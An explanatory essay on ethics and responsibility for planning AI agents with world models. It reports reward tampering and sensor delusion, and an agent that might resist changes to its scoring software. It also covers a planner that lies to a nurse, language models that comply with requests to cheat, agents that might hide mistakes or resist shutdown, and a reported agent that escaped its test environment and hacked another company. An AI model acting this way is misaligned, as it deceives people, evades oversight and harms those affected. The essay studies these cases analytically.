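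They can set that penalty only if the model represents noise. If it was trained on silent video, its rollouts won't include any noise to penalize. A more thorough search doesn't help either, because it might find a shortcut through the ward itself that saves another three seconds but wakes six people.

### When the score is a sensor reading

Suppose a robot arm has to close a drawer, and its planner scores each plan by how closely the predicted camera image matches an image of the closed drawer. The arm could push the drawer shut or hold a photograph of a closed drawer in front of the camera. A perfect world model would predict that both plans produce the target image, and the planner would choose whichever took less effort.

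Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme version of this problem. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's sensors and shows the agent whatever the agent programs it to show. An agent that maximises a reward signal would set the box to report the highest possible reward, which is 1, at every step. It would start doing so, at the latest, once it put the probability that such a box exists above:

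1 / (2 − r̄)

Here r̄ is the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent does not use it. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would also use the box. So would an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs, since it could use the box to make them monotonous. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau considered, only the one built to gain knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from inputs it has made itself.

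These arguments are theoretical and concern idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Curiosity is not a safe substitute for a good goal either, since a robot built only to learn might tip over a hundred mugs to see how they break.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a more ordinary example, in which a self-driving car stops driving after it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. The paper analyses Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy of scoring the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has just put a photograph in front of its camera can infer from its earlier actions that the drawer is still open, so the photograph earns it no reward.

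The remedy works only if the scoring software interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent also has to judge future plans with its present model. Otherwise it could raise its score by altering the model to show the drawer as shut. Similarly, an agent that judges plans with its present scoring software gains nothing by rewriting that software. But if it expects its designers to change the software, it might try to stop them, so Everitt and colleagues describe a version that plans as if the software will not change.

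A planner needs an accurate model for everything it does, not just for scoring beliefs. In an example from *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

### A robot that simulates a rescue

A planner can also score what happens to other people. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a "consequence engine", a simulator that runs alongside a robot's ordinary controller. Twice a second it could simulate about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and predict the danger to the robot and to anyone nearby. They illustrate it with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole, rating danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

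| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person were equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot would choose an action safe for itself. Here the person's safety depends on what the robot does, so it chooses the action least dangerous to them. It turns right, and the collision stops the person from reaching the hole.

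In the trials, a second small robot stood in for the person. It drove straight towards a virtual hole but swerved to avoid obstacles. The first robot intercepted it in every run. The researchers then added a second stand-in, so that two "people" were in danger at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

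The robot had enough time to save one of the two stand-ins. In the failed runs, it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned round and reached neither. It failed mainly because the two dangers scored about the same, it reconsidered every half second, and the score did not favour finishing a rescue it had started, not because it forecast badly. A small penalty for changing targets would probably have prevented many of these failures. Someone would still have to decide whom the robot should save when the choice is not arbitrary. Winfield left out such a rule partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it.

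The stand-ins were much easier to predict than people, and an overhead tracking system supplied all the positions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a later, more rigorous check of the logic, which formally verified that a model of the engine keeps people from harm when it can. The verification takes the ethical priorities as given, so it cannot show that they are right.

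Nor does good prediction make the goal good. In Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a humanoid robot knew which of two buttons would earn a reward, and another robot played a person who did not know. The first robot could do nothing, go to either button or point at either one. It predicted the result of each option and scored it in one of three ways:

helpful: score = value for the person

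competitive: score = value for the robot

aggressive: score = −(value for the person)

The helpful robot pointed to the correct button when the "person" headed for the wrong one. The competitive robot, with one line of code changed, ignored the "person" and took the reward itself. The aggressive robot waited until the "person" headed for the correct button and then pointed to the wrong one.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers alone cannot prevent such misuse and that laws are needed. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence for their claim that, without such laws, developing ethical robots will increase the risk of malicious use. This is because anyone who could write the prediction software could build the aggressive robot without an ethical one to copy.

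### Prices and hard limits

LeCun's proposed architecture includes "guardrail objectives" that "implement safety constraints" on the planner (LeCun, 2026, lecture slides). *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024, lecture slides) describes them as immutable and applies them to every predicted state, so a plan cannot pass through a dangerous state on its way to a safe one.

In the 2024 slides, however, the planner minimises the guardrail costs together with the cost of the task. This makes a guardrail a price, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. The hospital robot already works this way, since it accepts a 1% chance of a 600-second delay to save 30 seconds of travel. A hard limit works differently:

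minimise the task cost, subject to: risk ≤ limit

With a 0.5% limit on the chance of delaying a stretcher, the robot takes corridor B even if corridor A would save an hour. To get the same choice with a penalty instead of a limit, the designers would have to count a delay as more than 360,000 seconds. A hard limit is more dependable but can be the wrong choice, for instance if a patient urgently needs the medicine.

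Designers also have to choose the right measure of risk to limit. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of delaying a stretcher by ten minutes, and another is certain to delay it by six seconds. The average delay is six seconds in both cases, so a limit on the average would accept both plans or reject both. A limit of 0.5% on the chance of a delay longer than a minute would reject only the first. Designers could instead limit the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which is 600 seconds for the first plan and six for the second. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that no kind of limit is best for every purpose, because each needs something different, such as credible probabilities or good estimates of rare outcomes.

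*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply hard limits to plans made with a latent world model. The software translates the model's rollouts into predicted physical paths, widens each path by a margin based on the model's past errors, and checks whether the widened path crosses areas the vehicle must not enter. In three parking tests, the planner succeeded 84%, 82% and 99% of the time, with no observed violations.

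Parking suits this method because "do not hit the wall" translates easily into geometry. A limit such as "do not humiliate the patient" is harder to translate, so designers would have to use a substitute that software can measure, such as keeping two metres away from an undressed patient. A robot could obey that rule and still announce the patient's diagnosis to the whole ward. Planners also need a rule for choosing the least bad plan when every available plan breaks a limit.

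### Penalties for side effects

Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone. One response is to penalise large changes of any kind. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, the penalty depends on how much an action changes what the agent could do afterwards:

cost = task cost + λ × average change in the agent's ability to reach other goals, compared with doing nothing

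The other goals need not be related to the task. Suppose a linen trolley stands in the hospital robot's way. Pushing it aside saves 20 seconds but leaves it blocking a fire door, and the designers never told the robot to keep that door clear. If one of four test goals is to get through the door, the robot's ability to reach that goal falls from 100% to zero, and the average change across the four is 25%. With λ set at 100 seconds, the penalty is 25 seconds, so the robot goes round the trolley.

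This protects the fire door without a rule about fire doors. But the penalty measures what the robot can do, and waking a patient doesn't change that, so the robot would still drive past the ward at night. The penalty also discourages improvements. If the trolley were already blocking the door, moving it away would incur the same 25-second penalty.

### Counting only the harm an action causes

A doctor may care whether a patient died of the disease or of the treatment, even if the number of deaths is the same. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula for the difference. It compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as giving no treatment:

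harm = Σ P(y\* under the default | action, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome that might have happened under the default, and U is how good an outcome is for the person. Because of the "max", only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default count as harm.

In one example, a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a planner that scores only survival gives them the same score. But treatment 1 never kills anyone, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

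The agent then subtracts λ times the harm from the ordinary score. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Even a perfect transition model of the kind described so far would correctly predict 80% survival for both treatments, but could not determine how much harm either does. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so from the survival rates alone, the harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Calculating it exactly requires a causal model of how the treatment and the disease produce each outcome.

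Designers could avoid this by giving a death after treatment 2 a lower score, but only until conditions change. If treatment 1 began to kill people and treatment 2 stopped, the adjusted score would favour the more harmful treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any score based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will recommend needless harm after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains.

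Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an investor expects to earn $100 on average, and an AI assistant can add a guaranteed $10 to the market return. An assistant that penalises variation strongly enough will instead shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats the market's losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises only harm never reduces the expected return.

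They also applied the formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Lowering the dose somewhat from the one with the greatest average benefit cut predicted harm by 90% and predicted benefit by only 2%. This is a calculation from a model, not a result in patients, but it shows how much harm a planner may accept for a small gain when its score does not separate harm from benefit.

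For the hospital robot, the expected harm of corridor A is the six seconds of expected delay to a stretcher. The total for A is therefore 46 + 6λ, and the robot switches to B when λ is above 4. The result depends on the default, however. Failing to deliver a medicine counts as harmless if the default is that the robot stays in the pharmacy, but may count as serious harm if the default is that a porter delivers it.

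### Does planning make an agent a consequentialist?

Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. A planner that compares predicted outcomes and picks the best seems to follow this view by design. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield accepts that the consequence engine is consequentialist and says it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties.

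A duty can forbid an action even when the action would prevent more harm of the same kind than it causes. Suppose the hospital robot could block a junction, delaying one stretcher by ten minutes but sparing two others a ten-minute delay each. A planner that minimises total delay would block the junction, because doing so adds ten minutes of delay and prevents twenty. A duty not to delay stretchers would forbid this. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such duties "side constraints" because they limit how a person may pursue a goal and are not goals to maximise.

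Designers can build in a duty by removing plans that violate it before the planner scores them. Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* describes a controller that simulates each action, blocks the unsafe ones whatever their benefits, and then chooses among the rest in its usual way. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise describe people giving an agent a goal and constraints and leaving it to find the means. The objection therefore applies to planners that put everything into one score, not to planning in general.

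This reply works best for duties about the action itself. Software can check whether a plan includes entering a patient's room without knocking, and it can do so without a forecast. Checking a plan against a duty not to injure anyone does require a forecast, and almost every plan carries some risk of injury, so an absolute ban on that risk would stop the robot from moving at all. The designers have to set an acceptable risk, and it is hard to see how they could choose between one in a thousand and one in a million without considering what the robot's work is worth. That choice involves some weighing of consequences, though the designers do it once, in advance, and the planner cannot redo it for each trip.

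Strict duties can also prevent a rescue. A ban on colliding with people would have removed "turn right" from Winfield's table, and the person would have fallen into the hole. And since the planner searches for the best-scoring plan that passes the filter, it will tend to select plans that exploit gaps in a rule's wording. A rule against pushing patients may still allow a plan that pushes a bed with a patient in it.

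Counterfactual harm offers a compromise by giving extra weight to harm the agent causes without forbidding it outright. At the junction, the robot would compare a benefit of 1,200 seconds with a harm of 600 × (1 + λ). If λ is 1.5, the harm counts as 1,500 and the robot does not block the junction. It would still block the junction to spare ten stretchers a delay of 600 seconds each, a benefit of 6,000 seconds. People who think duties should give way in emergencies may find this reasonable, but it does not satisfy anyone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever they prevent.

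### Plans that work by steering people

The consequence engine's rescue worked because the robot's approach made the stand-in swerve. The button-pressing experiment relied on predicting that the "person" would go wherever the robot pointed. Both plans depend on someone else's response, and a planner can search for the response it needs just as it searches for a route.

Suppose a nurse is standing in corridor A. The model predicts that the nurse will step aside at once 70% of the time if the robot asks politely, and 95% of the time if it falsely announces an emergency. If the nurse stays put, the robot waits 20 seconds, so the expected wait is six seconds with the request and one second with the lie. A planner that scores only time will lie, though nobody designed it to deceive.

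Philosophers disagree about where influence becomes manipulation. Many accounts say it is manipulation to create false beliefs or exploit weaknesses such as fear or tiredness, but not to give someone a true and relevant reason. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if the person knew how it was supposed to work. The polite request passes this test, and the false emergency fails. The test is not always reliable, because flattery and guilt can work on people who see what is going on.

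Some researchers now want world models to represent what people believe, want and intend. According to gen-ai.news' *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (2026), relatively weak language models that tracked these mental states predicted people's actions better than stronger models that did not. The hardest part was modelling how events change people's beliefs and, in turn, their actions.

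A model of people's beliefs would also help a planner manipulate them. A planner without one can still manipulate people, since it could learn from recordings that saying "emergency" clears corridors without representing why. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more likes. But with a model of beliefs, a planner could invent a deception for one particular person in a situation that no recording covers. It could make "the nurse believes there is an emergency" a subgoal, much as grasping an object is a subgoal for a robot arm. Learning what each nurse believes would also mean watching staff closely, which adds to the privacy problems of digital twins.

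The same model could help to prevent manipulation. Designers could reject any plan that succeeds only if someone ends up with a false belief, which a planner can do only if its rollouts include people's beliefs. Without them, software could still check whether the robot's statements are true, but it would miss a plan that misleads with a gesture, as the aggressive robot did, or with true statements that leave something out. The rule would also stop a care robot from calming a frightened person with dementia by agreeing that a dead husband will be home soon, and carers disagree about whether that is wrong.

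The incentive to manipulate is especially strong when the score depends on what people report. If a hospital scores its robot on patient satisfaction, influencing patients' answers may raise the score more easily than improving their care. Similarly, if the planner gets a higher score each time a manager approves a plan, and its model predicts that a smooth video wins approval more often than an honest range of risks, it will show the video. The hospital can prevent this by deciding in advance what the manager sees, so that the planner has no choice about it.

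## Delegating a decision, and who answers for a wrong prediction

A ward manager could give the hospital robot exact orders, such as taking corridor B and slowing down at every doorway, or could just ask for the medicines as soon as possible. The second request leaves the robot to choose the route, and so to judge how likely each route is to harm someone and how much that harm should count against a faster delivery. The robot gets the likelihood of harm from its world model and the weight of that harm from penalties its designers set, and the manager may never have seen either number.

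### Cheating by setting a goal

People behave much less honestly when they can delegate in this way, as Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Their participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and ten sixes paid 60. Some of the 597 people in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

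| Method | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Said which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Picked training data with honest reports, some inflated reports or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

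In a second experiment, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those who had the option used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

The 15% is hard to compare with the other figures because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would count as honest 14% of the time, while someone who wrote rules at random almost never would. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers, so how they counted honest people does not explain the whole effect.

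Their explanation is that people who set a goal can profit from a lie without spelling it out. Someone who tells a program to report every 1 as a 6 has plainly asked it to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the program will make that profit. This is plausible, though participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility after the task showed no clear pattern, and the most anyone could gain by cheating was only 25 cents.

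In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the share was not significantly higher for the model than for the human. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, the models complied about 95% of the time and people about 40%, even though people earned more if they complied. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the figures were about 60% and 25%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each instruction reduced the cheating most.

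A planner can give people a better excuse than the dial did. In the die task, anyone who thought about it could see that lying was the only way to increase the profit. A manager who asks for a fast delivery may not know that the fastest plan involves lying to a nurse. But the planner has already simulated the lie, so the hospital could have the software list such steps before the robot sets off. A manager who chose not to read the list would have a much weaker excuse.

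### Whom onlookers blame

People who delegate by setting a goal may also expect others to blame them less. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with short stories in which an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the blame that the user and the AI deserved, from 0 to 100:

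| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Letting the AI choose the method reduced the user's blame by more than a third, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Ratings of how much each party had caused the loss followed the same pattern.

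In another experiment, however, readers blamed a person more than an AI for the same choice. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts, the person's blame rose to 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same.

Some ratings depended on details that had little to do with what the user did. When the story added a developer who had skipped the security tests, readers blamed the user less and the AI about as much. When the story described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same instruction. A company could therefore make its customers look less responsible just by describing its product as several parts.

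These were fictional stories about a crime, read by people in the UK and the US, so they don't show how people would judge an honest mistake in a forecast. They also don't show how much blame anyone deserves.

### Prediction, evidence or outcome

Suppose the hospital robot takes corridor A because its model predicts a 1% chance that the robot will delay a stretcher there, and the robot does delay one. The hospital's records supported an estimate of 10%. Someone could judge the choice by what the model predicted, by what the evidence supported, or by what happened.

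In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case that shows why the outcome is a poor guide to whether a decision was right. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A. Yet A is certain not to give the best result, so if only results mattered, her choice would be a mistake.

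A trip's outcome does not prove that the robot chose well or badly. If the true chance of a delay is 10% and that is too great a risk, nine trips out of ten will still go smoothly, so judging the robot by outcomes would excuse most of its bad choices.

Still, people find it hard to ignore the outcome when they assign blame. In his essay "Moral Luck" (1979), Thomas Nagel considers a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for a death. If no child appears, he has only neglected his brakes, although he has behaved the same way. Suppose two hospitals buy the same untested robot, and a patient dies because of a delay at one of them. Some philosophers think the hospitals are equally blameworthy and one was unlucky, while others accept that luck can make a person guilty of something worse.

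The hospital where the patient died has more to do in either case, since it must answer to a family. But if the two hospitals are equally blameworthy, the lucky one needs an investigation too. Outcomes are also evidence about the model. A delay is ten times as likely if its true chance is 10% rather than 1%, so even a single delay is a good reason to recheck the model.

Judging people by their own predictions has a different drawback because it excuses anyone who is unaware of the risk. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of a driver who has had several beers, thinks the risk of an accident is low and runs over a pedestrian. In another example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The doctor honestly believed the drug was harmless, but had been too lazy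 to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probability of harm he should have assigned given those warnings.

Philosophers call the doctor's problem culpable ignorance. In 1983, Holly Smith separated it into a "benighting act", such as failing to read the warnings, and the later act that does harm because of it. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that this leads to a regress. The doctor is to blame for the death only if he is to blame for not reading the warnings, and he may not have known that not reading them was wrong. Rosen concluded that blame must trace back to an act that somebody knew was wrong, and that we can rarely be confident of having found one. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to correct, if laziness or overconfidence kept them from doing so.

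FitzPatrick's standard is more useful for a hospital, since few people who skimp on testing think they are doing wrong. The same person usually commits both of Smith's acts, as when a doctor fails to read and then prescribes, but using a planner can separate them. In the hospital, engineers trained the model on night-time recordings months before the robot chose a corridor, and the robot could not detect what they had left out.

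### A formula for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define how blameworthy an action is for a bad outcome, compared with an alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(cost of alternative − cost of action, 0)) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the action makes the outcome than the alternative would, or zero if the action doesn't make it more likely. The rest of the formula lowers the score if the alternative would have cost more than the action. For example, if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. N sets how much the cost matters and must be larger than the cost of any available action. If there are several alternatives, the final score is the highest that any of them gives.

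For the hospital robot, corridor A costs 40 seconds of travel and corridor B costs 70, a difference of 30. Suppose B carries no risk of delaying a stretcher and N is 300:

with the model's 1%: 0.01 × (300 − 30) / 300 = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

with the records' 10%: 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09

The choice of N is partly subjective, but it affects the score less than the choice of probability does. N must be above 70, so the factor, here 0.9, could range from about 0.57 to just under 1, while replacing the model's probability with the one from the records multiplies the score by ten.

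The right choice can still have a positive score. If the chance really were 1%, A would be the better corridor by the robot's own costs and would still score 0.009. The formula measures blame for one outcome, so someone still has to weigh that blame against whatever else the action achieved.

The robot could not have used the 10% figure, because it had only the model. The gap between 0.009 and 0.09 is therefore a reason to look at the people who could have used that figure: the engineers who supplied night-time recordings, the testers who checked the model on more of the same, and the hospital staff who relied on the model even though their files held better records.

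The formula also applies to what these people did. Suppose a daytime trial would have exposed the error and sent the robot down corridor B. The testers skip it, and the robot makes 30 daytime trips through A before anyone notices, with a 96% chance of at least one delay. Even if the testers had reason to think there was only a 50% chance that daytime traffic was heavier, skipping the trial made a delay about 48 percentage points more likely. Unless the trial would have been very burdensome, their score is much higher than the 0.09 for a single trip, because one skipped test affects every trip that follows.

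The formula works less well when preventing harm takes several people. Suppose the error would be discovered only if an engineer reported that the recordings were made at night and the hospital then ran its own trial. Neither could change the result alone, so if each has good reason to believe the other won't act, both score close to zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem among fishermen who together exhaust a fishing ground. They suggest scoring the group as one person, which gives a score close to 1, but say more research is needed on how to divide that blame among its members.

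### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody could reasonably have known that a prediction was wrong. Suppose the engineers recorded trips at all hours, the testers ran daytime trials, and the hospital's records also supported a 1% chance of a stretcher being late, but the true chance was 10%. No one has a score above 0.009 for a trip, even though stretchers are late ten times as often as anyone expected.

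Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would make it common for nobody to be responsible for the harm a machine does, and called this a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. But neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after it has learned. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

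In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is several problems. There may be no one who deserves blame for a delay, no one who can explain to the patient why the robot chose that corridor, no official who can explain it to the public, and no one who feels obliged to prevent the next delay. They think new technical or legal tools alone will not close all of these gaps. They want designers to keep systems under "meaningful human control", which means that a system's behaviour should match the relevant human reasons and its demands on people should match what they are able to do.

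Others doubt there is a gap. Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that when one does not apply, people can still demand answers and hold someone to account. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. People already live with harm that is nobody's fault, such as storm damage or a medicine's unknown side effect.

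The critics seem right about most cases of blame. An engineer may be unable to predict which corridor a robot will take, but can easily foresee that a model trained only on night shifts may fail by day, and somebody chose to use the robot despite that risk. The gap in explanation is harder to dismiss. If a trained policy selected corridor A without simulating anything, there may be no forecast to show the patient, even when everyone took proper care.

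In a paper on medical AI, Nyholm and Lang suggest that people in such cases could volunteer to take some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. The hospital is a natural candidate, since it chose the robot, benefits from it and can withdraw it. Its promise would mean little unless it committed the hospital to specific actions, such as explaining every serious delay to the patient and stopping the robot until it can give that explanation.

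### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo, with a human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software predicted:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
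|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

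The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Every time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. The sensors tracked her until the crash, so the car had the data for a much better prediction, but the engineers' design kept the software from using it.

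Within the braking limits that Uber had set, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in just over two seconds. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact should have been enough, but the software recognised the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, without warning the operator, while the system checked the danger or the operator took over. Uber had also programmed the system not to brake hard if that could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. The system then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

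Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Both companies had an interest in these results.

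Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. Operators who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber made this more likely by removing the second operator from each car. Uber also rarely checked the video it had of its operators. The NTSB also cited Arizona's lax oversight and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside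 a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the show, and that Uber should share the blame. The prosecutor replied that her "one job and one job only" was to keep her eyes on the road.

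Vasquez may have been a moral crumple zone, as described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). The term refers to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The journalist John Naughton applied the term to Vasquez in an Observer column, which he reposted on his blog, Memex.

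The term fits only partly. Vasquez had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so she was not a powerless scapegoat. But she did not decide to discard Herzberg's earlier positions, switch off Volvo's brakes or remove the second operator. Those decisions also applied to every other car in the fleet, and test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Given the evidence available to Uber, these choices were dangerous on all of those trips, including those that ended without incident.

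### Predicting consequences and bearing them

Vasquez could have gone to prison, unlike the software that mispredicted Herzberg's path. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that better prediction will not remove this difference. When a hospital trusts a porter, it relies partly on the porter knowing that they could lose their job over a reckless decision. A robot with an excellent world model can predict that it will delay a stretcher, but it has no job to lose. If its score favours speed strongly enough, it will delay the stretcher anyway, and better forecasts may even help it find shortcuts whose harm shows up later.

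One reply is to hold the company responsible, as people already do with autopilots. DeBardeleben partly agrees but says that the threat of liability must lead to precautions before the agent acts. For example, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. He adds that giving agents something of their own to lose could backfire, because an agent trying to protect its position might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

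The argument probably overstates how well personal consequences work. Vasquez had a lot to lose and still looked away from the road. Many of the people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments refused to cheat even when refusing cost them money, so their honesty didn't depend on fear of punishment. And a 600-second penalty for delaying a stretcher influences the robot's choice before it acts, much as the threat of dismissal is meant to influence a porter's.

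The penalty cannot cover harm that nobody listed, such as waking patients at night. A porter who worries about complaints will avoid waking them even if the job description does not mention it. DeBardeleben's point therefore matters most for agents with broad powers in places where designers cannot list everything that might go wrong.

Holding the owner responsible also requires an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Courts can already seize a ship whose owner is out of reach, and the paper proposes that a court could similarly seize such an agent's money or shut it down. The money might pay for some of the damage, but a planner would take the threat into account only if losing money lowered its score. The hospital robot has an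 owner, so it doesn't need to be treated this way.

### Does responsibility follow intention?

In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each step. DeBardeleben rejects the claim that the model "went rogue", because the agent was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

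In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) calls this way of talking a moral crumple zone in reverse, because blame falls on the machine instead of the people behind it. Singhal argues that a model's judgment comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drew up its rules. On this view, when a model does something unacceptable, those people failed to foresee the situation.

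In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) turns this idea into a method. Every machine-learning system starts with a goal that people chose. Other people then choose its training data, decide where to use it, give it instructions and monitor it. Hilbert proposes tracing the harm back through these choices and grading each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

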